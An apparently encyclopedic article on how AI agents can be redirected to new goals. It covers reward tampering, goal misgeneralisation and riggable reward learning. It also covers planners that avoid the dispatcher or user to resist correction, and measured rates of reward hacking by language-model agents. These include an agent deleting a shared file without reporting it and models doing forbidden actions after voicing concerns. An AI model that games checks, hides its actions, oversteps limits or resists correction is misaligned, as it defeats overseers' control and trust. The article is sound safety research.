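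The 2026 paper also improves the bound for a limited number of goals. This bound contains a second term that the short formula leaves out, which was H⁶A⁴S⁴/ε in the 2023 result and is H⁴AS²/ε in the 2026 one. If we ignore constants and logarithms, then for 1,024 states, 4 actions and episodes of 64 steps, the 2023 bound is close to the short formula only if ε is below about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, and the 2026 bound only if ε is below about 0.000015. Since the total reward can be as high as 64, few users would need such accuracy. At ordinary accuracies, these two results do not establish that preparing for many goals takes as few trials as preparing for one.

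The factor of S also depends on treating every state as unrelated to the others. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL in Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) reports that when an environment's transitions and rewards are linear in known features, exploring without a reward is no harder than exploring with one.

### When preparation pays for itself

An agent with a goal input often costs more to prepare and less to redirect. If T is the cost of preparing an agent, c is the cost of each change of goal and m is the number of changes, the total cost is T + mc. The agent with a goal input is cheaper overall when:

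$$T_{\text{input}} + m\,c_{\text{input}} < T_{\text{reward}} + m\,c_{\text{reward}}$$

If its preparation costs more and each change costs less, this is equivalent to:

$$m > \frac{T_{\text{input}} - T_{\text{reward}}}{c_{\text{reward}} - c_{\text{input}}}$$

Suppose the keypad robot needs 100 practice trips for each of the 1,024 room numbers, or 102,400 in all, and the other robot needs no equivalent training. Each time the goal changes, the other robot needs an average of 512.5 trips to search for the new room, while the keypad robot needs no search trips once the new number is typed in. Since 102,400 / 512.5 = 199.8, the keypad robot has used fewer trips in total, on average, from the 200th change of goal.

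With the reward that halves the candidates, a search takes only 10 trips, so the keypad saves trips overall only after about 10,240 changes. With the reward on the ring, a search takes two trips, and that number rises to about 51,200. A more informative reward shortens the search, so it takes more changes to justify adding a goal input.

Information, trials and training have to be measured in the same unit, which may require some judgement. A practice trip in a simulator may use almost no resources, while a failed delivery in a real building makes someone wait. Preparing an agent to take goals may also require no more work than preparing one without them, or even less, as it did for the robot arm trained with hindsight experience replay. An agent that adapts quickly to new tasks, such as AdA, may itself need a lot of preparation.

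In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2026) calculates how many tasks an agent needs before exploring once for every possible reward takes fewer episodes than learning each task separately. Learning m tasks separately takes m times SAH³/ε² episodes, where S is the number of states, while exploring once takes about S²A/ε² times some power of H. With the newest bounds, that power is also H³, so the two are equal when m = S. A robot in an environment with 1,024 states would therefore need about 1,024 goals before exploring once took fewer episodes.

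That figure could be too high for a real robot because it is based on a guarantee that covers every conceivable reward function. If the goals come from a list of moderate size, Li and colleagues' bound suggests that exploring once needs only a few goals before it takes fewer trials than learning each task separately, at least at the very high accuracies where the bound is tight. The figure could also be too low, because Steier's comparison assumes that an agent learning one task at a time starts from nothing each time. A robot that kept its map after the first task would need fewer trials for the second, which would delay the break-even point.

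### Goals that people can recognise but not write down

These comparisons assume that somebody can write the message. The dispatcher knows the room number, but people often have goals they can recognise more easily than describe. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives the example of a simulated robot's backflip, which is "simple to judge but challenging to specify".

The robot began by moving at random. From time to time, a person watched two short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. A separate model learned a reward function that fit these choices, and the robot trained on that reward. The system collected more judgements where it was most uncertain about which clip was better.

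The robot learned to backflip from about 900 human judgements of examples. These took less than an hour of the person's time, or about four seconds each. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a less elegant backflip.

Besides human time, the method required about 70 hours of simulated experience, which the robot accumulated while it learned from the judgements. A simulator can run much faster than real time, but a physical robot would have had to move for all of those hours. Unlike typing a room number, the method also retrained the robot's policy.

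The main difficulty with the handwritten function was working out which measurements to combine, such as the robot's height and the speed of its rotation, and how much weight to give each, rather than the function's length. It is about 190 characters of code, or roughly 1,500 bits as plain text. The feedback contained at most about 900 bits, because each judgement carries at most one bit. Nobody could have written the 900 answers in advance, because every answer refers to two particular clips.

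For some goals, nobody knows how to write a formula, even given more time. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a good summary is hard to define without human input. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert makes the same argument about language models in general. People cannot write a precise function for what they want from a model's answers, so developers train it on people's preferences between answers.

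Once a reward model has learned to predict those preferences, it can be reused to label thousands of new examples without further human input. It could also supply the labels for an agent that takes a whole reward function as its input. Training on preferences can also let a short message specify a goal later. A user can request a good summary from a language model in a few words because the model has already learned much of what people mean by that.

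## How each way of retargeting fails

A short message is an easy way to redirect an agent only if the agent acts on it as the sender intended. An agent can misread or ignore its goal input. An agent that works from reward can learn to control the reward instead of earning it. Some agents also have a reason to prevent anyone from changing their goal.

### Goal inputs that the agent ignores or misreads

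Suppose that on every practice trip the keypad robot made, the person waiting for the parcel had left the door of the requested room open. The robot could have earned full reward by driving to the open door without reading the keypad. If it learned to do that, it will drive to 803 when the dispatcher types 212 but 803 is the open room.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study failures of this kind. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent in unfamiliar conditions keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. In a failure of capability, it does nothing sensible at all. To separate the two, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. One treats the agent as pursuing some reward function R, and the other treats it as a device d that follows a fixed rule without any goal:

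$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here η is the prior probability of each reward function or device. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in the new conditions but p_agt is larger than p_dev on average. A robot that drives straight to 803 after someone types 212 would probably meet this definition, while one that circles the lobby would not.

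Langosco and colleagues presented the first experimental demonstrations in 2022. Their agents had no goal input and learned simple video games from reward:

| What earned reward | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a coin | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Usually ran past the coin to the end |
| Reaching some cheese in a maze | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
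| Reaching a yellow line in a maze | Yellow line anywhere | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Opening chests with keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Usually collected every key before opening the remaining chests |

In the coin and cheese games, the reward function was correct throughout, but during training the agent could earn the same reward by following a simpler rule such as "go right". Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made the agent much less likely to follow that rule instead of seeking the coin. A goal input has the same weakness, because the agent learns to associate a message with whatever earned reward when the message was present, which may be an open door rather than what the message describes.

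*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if a planner's idea of reward is wrong, a better model of its environment can make things worse, because the planner will pursue the wrong goal more competently.

Changing what training optimises may help more. Suppose the requested door was closed on one practice trip in 1,000. A robot that follows open doors loses at most 0.1% of its average reward, so training that maximises the average could easily settle on this policy. Minimax expected regret instead judges a policy by the environment in which it loses most compared with the best possible policy. The robot loses all its reward when the requested door is closed, so this criterion rejects its policy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises expected reward,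 but not when it approximately achieves minimax regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, although they did not always find the minimax regret policy.

An agent can also understand its goal input and still be unable to reach some goals. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, trained small UVFAs on an 8 × 8 grid with a reward only for reaching the goal. Twenty training runs differed only in their random seeds, but their success rates over all starts and goals ranged from 26% to 67%. Success also varied widely between goals. One agent reached the cell (3, 4) from every start but failed from most starts when its goal was (4, 3).

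Dash predicts such failures from the cells next to the goal. Local goal support is the share of those neighbouring cells from which the agent's next move enters the goal:

$$\text{LGS}(g) = \frac{1}{|N(g)|}\sum_{s \in N(g)} \mathbf{1}\{f_g(s) = g\}$$

N(g) is the set of g's neighbours, and f_g(s) is the cell the agent moves to from s. If the support is zero, the agent can never reach g, because its last move would have to come from a neighbour. Dash also predicted that every goal with support of 0.5 or less would fail, counting a goal as failed if the agent reached it from fewer than a quarter of starts. Of the goals predicted to fail, 92.1% did, and these made up 92.9% of all failures.

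The check needs at most four queries to the policy, while testing a goal fully takes 63 trips. But high support doesn't guarantee success, because from further away the agent may get stuck in another cell or go round in a loop. Over all the settings Dash tried, a single such trap captured at least half the grid for 54% of the combinations of policy and goal. The method assumes a small, predictable world and an agent that never acts at random, so it does not yet apply to a robot with a camera.

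### Agents that control their reward

Legg and Hutter included the mechanism that gives reward in the environment. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyzes what happens when an agent can interfere with that mechanism, and distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. The courier would tamper with the reward function if it reprogrammed the building to give a reward of 1 in every room. It would tamper with the inputs if it hung a sign reading "212" on the nearest door, since the rule would stay the same but receive false information.

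They analyse these possibilities with causal influence diagrams, in which nodes stand for the agent's actions, its rewards and everything else that matters, and arrows show what influences what. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its actions to one of its rewards. If Θ₂ is the reward function in force at step 2, S₂ the state and R₂ the reward, two such paths start from the first action A₁:

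$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad\qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$$

The designer wants the agent to earn reward by changing the state of the world, which is the left-hand path. Earning it along the right-hand path is tampering. An incentive can exist only where there is a path, though a path doesn't guarantee one.

In one example, an agent on a grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the reward for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both to +1 and collect everything.

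The proposed remedy is to judge every plan by the reward function in force when the agent makes the plan. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 2007 on agents that can rewrite their own code. At step k, the agent replaces the sum on the left with the one on the right:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

If the courier considers reprogramming the building and then staying parked, it now scores that plan by the current rule. The plan scores 0 because no parcel reaches room 212.

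This doesn't prevent the trick with the sign, because today's rule would still accept the false information. To address that, Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's proposal to base reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of on what its sensors show. The courier knows it moved the sign, so it does not believe it is at room 212. The reward function must then interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, which may be difficult when those beliefs are the internal state of a neural network. Neither remedy corrects a reward function that was wrong from the start.

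### Agents that influence what they learn about their goal

An agent that learns its goal from people can go wrong without touching any reward mechanism, by steering what they tell it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two properties that would prevent this. Let h be the complete history of an agent's actions and observations, and let the learning process ρ assign a probability P(R | h, ρ) to each reward function R. The process is uninfluenceable if the environment µ alone determines how likely each reward function is to be the right one, and the history only provides evidence about µ:

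$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

A process is unriggable if the reward function the agent expects to end up with, averaged over everything that might happen, is the same for every policy π:

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\,R \quad\text{does not depend on } \pi$$

A reward-learning process is riggable if the agent can push the result towards a goal that is easier to achieve. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the agent can still influence some unriggable processes.

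In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1. The type of process depends on what the child knows about the parents:

| What the child knows | Type of process | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but not which career they favour | Uninfluenceable | Either parent reveals the same fact |
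| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | The chance of "banker" is always one half, but the parents may disagree |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | The child chooses the career by choosing whom to ask |

Suppose that asking the mother in the riggable case lowers the reward by 1 under either reward function. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 the child would get by asking the father. Yet under either reward function alone, asking the father is better. A future banker would get 10 instead of 9, and a future doctor 1 instead of 0. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. If the process is riggable, some relabelling of the reward functions always produces one.

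An agent can also avoid learning. In a small grid version of the example, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", but it would officially remain uncertain until it asked. It avoided them both and went for the banker's money. The agent calculated the value of this as 4.9, but the value under the doctor's reward function was −0.1.

Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the goal to something the agent cannot affect. If an agent is told to follow the instructions someone will put in an envelope in an hour, it can write those instructions itself. It would gain nothing by writing them if its goal were to follow the instructions that person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on.

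This protection makes later retargeting harder. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. For example, if the robot's reward always depends on the number the keypad shows, and the robot can reach the keys, it can type in the nearest room's number. An agent that follows the hypothetical envelope avoids that problem, but Everitt and colleagues note that it may ignore a real correction that its users would not have made in the hypothetical case.

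### When an agent resists a change of goal

Whether an agent has a reason to resist retargeting depends on how it values a future in which its goal has changed. Suppose the courier is on its way to room 803, where one delivery earns 1 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. The short route takes three moves but passes the dispatcher, who will redirect the robot to room 212. It would then arrive there on its tenth move and earn 1 under the new rule. The long route to 803 takes six moves and avoids the dispatcher. Four kinds of agent would value the routes as follows:

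| Agent | Short route | Long route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with one fixed goal per episode | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.9⁵ = 0.59 | Accepts redirection |
| Agent that values all future reward, under whatever rule then applies | 0.9⁹ = 0.39 | 0.59 | Avoids the dispatcher |
| Planner that judges by its current goal and foresees the change | 0 | 0.59 | Avoids the dispatcher |
| Planner that judges by its current goal and ignores the change | 0.81 | 0.59 | Accepts redirection |

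Dash's agents are examples of the policy with a fixed goal. Each training episode had a single goal, which was also used to compute the value of the next state. These values contain no term for a change of goal, so training gives the agent no reason to avoid one. This assumes that nobody changed the goal during an episode and that the agent could not reach the keypad during training. If trainers redirected the robot mid-episode but kept scoring it by the old goal, it could learn that passing the dispatcher reduces its reward. Retargeting also requires the agent to have learned the goal its designers intended. A robot that follows open doors would ignore the new number without resisting it.

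The learning algorithm may also matter. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning tends to ignore future changes of goal, while some versions of SARSA, a related algorithm, take them into account. Q-learning values the next state as if the agent will take the best action there, whereas SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes, which may already serve a different goal.

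An agent that values all future reward, such as AIXI, resists a change of goal only if it expects the change to reduce its reward. If deliveries to 212 earned 2 instead of 1, the short route would be worth 0.77 and the robot would go to meet the dispatcher. This assumes that the agent can predict both the change and the rewards that would follow. But such an agent also has the incentive to tamper.

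The planner that foresees the change resists it for a different reason. It judges plans by its current goal, and it would stop working towards that goal if redirected. Everitt and colleagues attribute this argument to Stephen Omohundro, who made it in 2008. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, this planner avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Judging plans by the current reward function therefore removes the incentive to rewrite the function but can create an incentive to protect it.

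Everitt and colleagues show that preserving the reward function is the only incentive such a planner can have towards it, provided three assumptions hold:

- The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if, say, other people treat the robot better when they know its goal.
- It carries no information about how the world works. This fails if the dispatcher chose 212 because 803 is locked, since the robot could then learn something useful from the change.
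- It gives reward for states of the world, and not for which reward function is in force.

The planner that ignores the change makes each choice as if it would pursue its present goal forever. In the grid, it neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds. The proof needs only the first and third assumptions. But the planner also does nothing to protect its goal from accidental changes. It can also waste effort, for example by filling the goal area with rocks that it later has to clear away.

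An agent could instead treat the user's corrections as evidence about a fixed goal that it does not fully know. In the grid, it would go to the user as soon as possible if it knew the correction was trustworthy. But if its designers gave it a poor model of how users make corrections, it might dismiss a valid one as uninformative. All these results describe ideal planners, and Everitt and colleagues derived them from diagrams and left experimental tests for later work.

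### Language-model agents that pursue the score

A language-model agent receives its task in words, but its developers trained it partly by rewarding results, so it may pursue a high score instead of the task. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. This definition covers more than tampering, because an agent can exploit a badly designed check without altering it.

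Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The figure for each model is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table also includes figures reported by Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, for Claude Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash:

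| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%. But the gap between the highest and lowest scores is far too large to be chance, so frequent cheating isn't an unavoidable result of how developers now train these models.

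The rates do not show how often an agent was pursuing the score. According to Faisal, Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, but also reaching a goal in a way that undermines that goal and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. The agent could have been pursuing the stated task carelessly.

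Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested whether written instructions can stop models from cheating for a higher score. He gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks, with and without instructions to solve them legitimately. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with no such instruction to 8.5% with the strictest one, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and in four models a prompt against cheating sometimes increased it. The instructions changed what most models did but did not fully replace the objective they already had.

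Misreading does not explain all of this. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out anyway. The institute had not prompted any model to cheat. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes its cheating rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor may have missed some cheating.

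Other agents' behaviour can also change what an agent pursues, without any new instruction from its user. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem with an empty shared record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat.

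## Whether equal universal intelligence scores can hide different retargeting costs

Two agents can have exactly the same universal intelligence score, Υ, even though one accepts a new goal in a ten-bit message and the other needs hundreds of trips to find it. In the simplest example, the test never uses the goal input. Other examples work even when the goal message counts as one of the agent's observations, but some of them depend on how the environments are weighted. Constructions and calculations below without a named source are this reference's own.

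### A goal input that the test never uses

Let agent A be any policy π that learns from reward. Agent B contains a copy of π and also has a keypad. While the keypad is blank, B does exactly what π would do. When someone enters a goal g, B switches to a policy π_g that pursues g. With h for the history so far and m for the contents of the keypad, B's rule is:

$$\beta(h, m) = \begin{cases} \pi(h) & \text{if } m \text{ is blank}\\ \pi_g(h) & \text{if } m = g \end{cases}$$

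For Legg and Hutter, an agent is only its policy, which takes the history and nothing else as input. The keypad is not part of that history, and nobody types on it during the test. B is therefore the same function as A and earns the same expected reward in every environment:

$$\Upsilon(B) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^{\pi} = \Upsilon(A)$$

The two scores would be equal under any other weights too. If π is AIXI, both agents have the highest possible score. But in the building with 1,024 rooms, a dispatcher can redirect B with ten bits, while A has to search for its new room. The score also doesn't depend on how well B pursues a typed goal, so a third robot whose keypad made it drive in circles would have the same Υ.

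*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case, a program that checks the computer's clock when it starts, then acts as one agent if it is morning and another if it is afternoon. Such a program is easy to write, but it has no counterpart in a formal framework without a clock. B also has no single counterpart once someone uses the keypad. With 1,024 rooms, it amounts to 1,025 policies, one for each room number and one for the blank keypad, and each has its own Υ. The scores for typed numbers would probably be low, because a robot with 803 on its keypad would keep driving to room 803 in environments that reward something else.

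An agent's internal design can also affect how hard it is to retarget. A robot that plans with a map and one that looks up each move in a table could follow the same policy and so get equal scores, but the second would be much harder to reprogram. Legg and Hutter write that they do not care whether a high-scoring agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table of precomputed answers.

### Messages that arrive as observations

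A defender of the measure can reply that anything the agent receives from outside, including a message, should count as an observation. On this view, the typed number belongs in the history, and the sum already includes environments that display a goal. B could use those displays and A might not, so their scores would usually differ.

Equal scores are still possible, because an agent that ignores messages can make up for the lost reward in other environments. A toy version of the measure could have three environments. In the first, the task is fixed. In the second, a message states the goal, but the goal changes before any agent could find it by trial and error. In the third, the goal is hidden but stays the same long enough to be worth searching for.

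| Environment | Weight | Score of the searcher | Score of the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed task | 1/2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Announced goal | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Hidden goal | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Weighted total | | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A dispatcher who plans to send messages should choose the reader, but can't tell this from the totals. The less weight the announced goal has, the smaller the advantage the searcher needs on the fixed task to match the reader's total. If that weight were 1/1,024, the searcher's disadvantage of 0.4 on the announced goal would lower its total by only about 0.0004, which an advantage of 0.0008 on the fixed task would offset.

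The numbers in the table are invented, and two real agents would rarely match exactly. However, a theorem by Alexander and colleagues provides a way to produce exact matches. Suppose an agent picks one of several policies at random before it starts and keeps to it throughout. Its Υ is then the average of the policies' scores, weighted by the chance of picking each. Suppose a reader scores 0.76, a searcher 0.75 and some weak agent 0.26. An agent that acts as the reader with probability 0.98 and as the weak agent otherwise scores:

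$$0.98(0.76) + 0.02(0.26) = 0.75$$

This agent has exactly the searcher's score, and a message will redirect it 98% of the time.

The theorem takes some work to prove because Legg and Hutter's agents are functions of the history and have no private memory to store a random choice. Alexander and colleagues solve this problem with Bayes' rule. At each step, their combined policy calculates the probability that it is following each of the original policies, given its own past actions, and sets the probabilities for its next action accordingly.

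### The weight of environments that announce a goal

How much an agent loses by ignoring messages depends on the total weight of the environments in which messages help. It may seem that this weight must be tiny for complicated goals. Suppose an environment displays one particular goal g and rewards the agent for achieving it. Anyone could recover g by running the environment's program, so the program cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of g. The environment's weight is therefore at most about:

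$$2^{-K(g)}$$

For example, suppose the goal is a route of 1,000 left and right turns, with a reward only for completing the whole route correctly. Most such routes have no pattern and take about 1,000 bits to describe. An environment that displays and rewards one of them has a weight of about 2^(−1,000), or roughly 10^(−301), so whether an agent can follow that particular route makes almost no difference to its score.

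But an environment can also generate the route at random. Its program tosses a coin 1,000 times, displays the results, and rewards the agent if it makes the same turns. The program contains no particular route, so it can be short however complicated the routes are. Specifying the number 1,000 takes at most 19 bits in a simple code that marks its own end. Legg and Hutter's set includes environments like this because only the probabilities have to be computable. They give the example of coin flips, where the distribution is computable even though a typical infinite sequence drawn from it is not.

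Suppose the whole program takes 100 bits. Its weight is then 2^(−100), about 10^271 times the weight of one typical route. An agent that reads the display can earn nearly all the reward, while one that ignores it has one chance in 2^1,000 of guessing the route. Using goal messages therefore does raise an agent's Υ score, even when the messages describe complicated goals.

The environments with a single fixed route also matter when taken together. Each needs at most about 1,100 bits, which covers the shared program and 1,000 more bits to spell out the route. There are 2^1,000 of them, so their combined weight is at least about:

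$$2^{1{,}000}\cdot 2^{-1{,}100} = 2^{-100}$$

Together, the complicated goals have as much weight as the environment that picks a route at random, so it would be wrong to dismiss them as a group just because each one has a negligible weight.

In the test that Legg and Veness built from randomly generated programs, programs of ten symbols or fewer made up almost 40% of the environments, but a significant share had 20 symbols or more. At about 30 symbols, many environments looked incomprehensible to the researchers. We can't tell from a program's length whether its environment includes a message stating the goal, so we can't use these figures to estimate how much an agent would gain by reading messages.

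An agent raises its Υ score by using messages to earn reward, which doesn't always mean obeying them. Adding a few bits to the program can swap left and right in the display. B's keypad has a fixed meaning, so if B treated the display as typed input, it would follow every swapped route wrongly. An agent that learned from its first few failures could follow later routes in both versions. Other short programs display a goal unrelated to the reward, and an agent that always obeyed would do badly in them.

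This matters when a message and the reward conflict. Suppose the dispatcher sends the message "212" but the building keeps rewarding the robot for going to room 803. A robot that maximises its reward will learn to ignore the message, and it can still have a high Υ. The dispatcher would probably prefer B, which goes to 212.

### How often the goal changes

The effect of searching on the score also depends on how long the goal lasts. Suppose each visit to a room takes one step and the right room gives the same reward every time. After each change of goal, a robot without a keypad loses 512 steps on average, while a robot that can read the new room number loses none.

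| Steps between changes of goal | Share of reward lost by searching |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.05% |
| 100,000 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 51% |
| 100 | at least 95% |

When the goal lasts a million steps, the two robots score almost the same. When the goal changes every 1,000 steps, the searching robot earns about half as much as the other. In the last row, the searching robot usually fails to find the room before the goal changes again.

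Υ covers both environments whose goal changes often and environments whose goal rarely changes. Genewein and colleagues stress that the set of all computable tasks includes highly dynamic ones. A program that changes the goal every 1,000 steps is about as short as one that changes it every million, so this difference alone has little effect on an environment's weight.

The schedule of payments matters as well, even if the goal never changes. One way to respect Legg and Hutter's cap of 1 on the total reward is to pay a millionth per step for a million steps. A robot that has to find one room among 1,024 then still earns more than 99.9% of the total. Another way is to offer 2^(−k) at step k, so that half the reward is available on the first visit. If the robot finds the room on visit j, it earns 2^(−(j−1)) in total from then on. Its average is:

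$$\frac{1}{1{,}024}\sum_{j=1}^{1{,}024} 2^{-(j-1)} \approx \frac{2}{1{,}024} \approx 0.002$$

A robot that knew the room from the start would earn a reward of 1. The building, the goal and the search are the same in both cases, but searching reduces the reward by less than 0.1% under one schedule and by 99.8% under the other.

Practical versions of the measure have to choose a schedule for weighting the cycles. Legg and Veness could not tell whether a random program would respect the cap, so they dropped it. They considered a discount factor instead, but it would have given the least weight to the later cycles, when an agent has usually learned the most. They settled on trials of fixed length in which every cycle counts equally. In a trial of 100,000 cycles, a search that wasted 512 of them would lose the agent about 0.5% of the available reward.

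A change of goal late in an agent's life can have almost no effect on its score. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use a version of the measure with a fixed discount. They restate a result by Tor Lattimore about two policies that make the same choices for the first k steps. With a discount factor γ, their values in any environment differ by at most:

$$\left|V^{\pi_1} - V^{\pi_2}\right| \le \gamma^k$$

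Leike and Hutter use this to construct an agent that does whatever AIXI would do for the first k steps and then repeats a single action forever. The agent needs only a finite, though enormous, table. With γ = 0.99 and k = 1,000, its score is within 0.00005 of AIXI's. From step 1,001 onwards, no message or reward can change what it does, even though its Υ is almost the highest possible.

This example needs no keypad or other hidden channel, so moving messages into the observations does not affect it. It also works without a fixed discount, although k then has no simple formula. AIXI's total reward, averaged over all environments, is finite, so the part that arrives after step k shrinks towards zero as k grows. The copy can lose at most that part.

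### The choice of reference computer

All these weights depend on the reference machine, the computer that determines how long each program is. Leike and Hutter show how much freedom this leaves. Take any universal prior, which is a set of weights that gives every computable environment more than zero. Keep part of the total weight as it is and move the rest to one chosen environment ρ. The result is another universal prior. If half the weight moves, an agent's new score is:

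$$\Upsilon'(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Upsilon(\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}V_\rho^\pi$$

This is enough to separate the two agents in the toy example, in either direction:

| Weights | Searcher | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Half moved to the announced goal | 0.625 | 0.825 |
| Half moved to the hidden goal | 0.825 | 0.625 |

Leike and Hutter put 99.9% of the weight on a single heaven and hell environment. Every agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action. If the 99.9% went to an environment that announces goals, Υ would almost entirely measure how well an agent uses the announcements. Leike and Hutter also prove that any computable policy, including one that does nothing, scores very close to the maximum under some universal prior.

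The choice of reference machine can make AIXI itself hard to redirect. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" that gives a lot of weight to an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of environments as long as the agent follows some chosen policy. If the agent ever departs from that policy, the environment gives no reward from then on. An agent that never departs from the policy never receives evidence against this possibility, so AIXI keeps following the policy as long as it expects doing so to yield more than some small reward ε.

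Suppose the chosen policy is to drive to room 803 every time, and ε is 0.01. The dispatcher cuts the reward there from 1 to 0.05 and offers a reward of 1 in room 212. This version of AIXI will keep driving to 803. If the same prior also defines Υ, this agent has the highest score of any agent.

Requiring a short translation between the machine behind such a prior and an ordinary one would not be enough to exclude these priors. Leike and Hutter estimate that, with ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only about seven extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. The translation in the other direction is longer because it must describe the chosen policy, but always driving to 803 is easy to describe. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that requiring short translations only replaces the choice of machine with the choice of which machine to use as the standard.

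The same work contrasts AIXI with systems that only predict. When a universal predictor forecasts a computable sequence of bits, changing its universal Turing machine alters its number of mistakes by at most a constant. No such theorem can hold for AIXI, because what an agent observes depends on its actions. A robot that never enters room 212 never learns what reward it would receive there, whereas a predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed.

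Legg and Hutter expected a change of reference machine to have little effect on highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. Legg and Veness say different machines would favour different skills. A machine resembling the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments that lists describe compactly, and one resembling Prolog would favour logical rules. If the machine has to be complex, they suggest one that resembles the real world, so that each challenge is about as likely as it is in reality. People often state goals to each other, so environments that announce a goal would probably be common on such a machine.

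The choice of machine does not affect all the examples in the same way:

| Pair of agents | Their scores | When this holds |
|---|---|---|
| The same policy with and without an unused goal input | Exactly equal | For any weights |
| AIXI and a copy that stops responding after step k | Within γ^k of each other | For any weights, given a fixed discount γ |
| The searcher and the reader in the toy example | Exactly equal | Only if announced and hidden goals have equal weight |
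| A searcher and a reader mixed with a weak agent | Exactly equal | For one mixing probability, which depends on the weights |

### Whether a measure of ability should count redirection

A defender of Υ can accept all these examples and still deny that they reveal a fault. Legg and Hutter set out to measure ability, and how easily someone else can choose the agent's goal is a different property, which a measure of ability need not capture.

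Legg and Hutter make a similar argument about computing resources. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They therefore leave efficiency out of their definition of intelligence, though they consider it an important goal for artificial intelligence and suggest comparing agents by intelligence per unit of computation. Retargeting cost could likewise be a quantity separate from intelligence.

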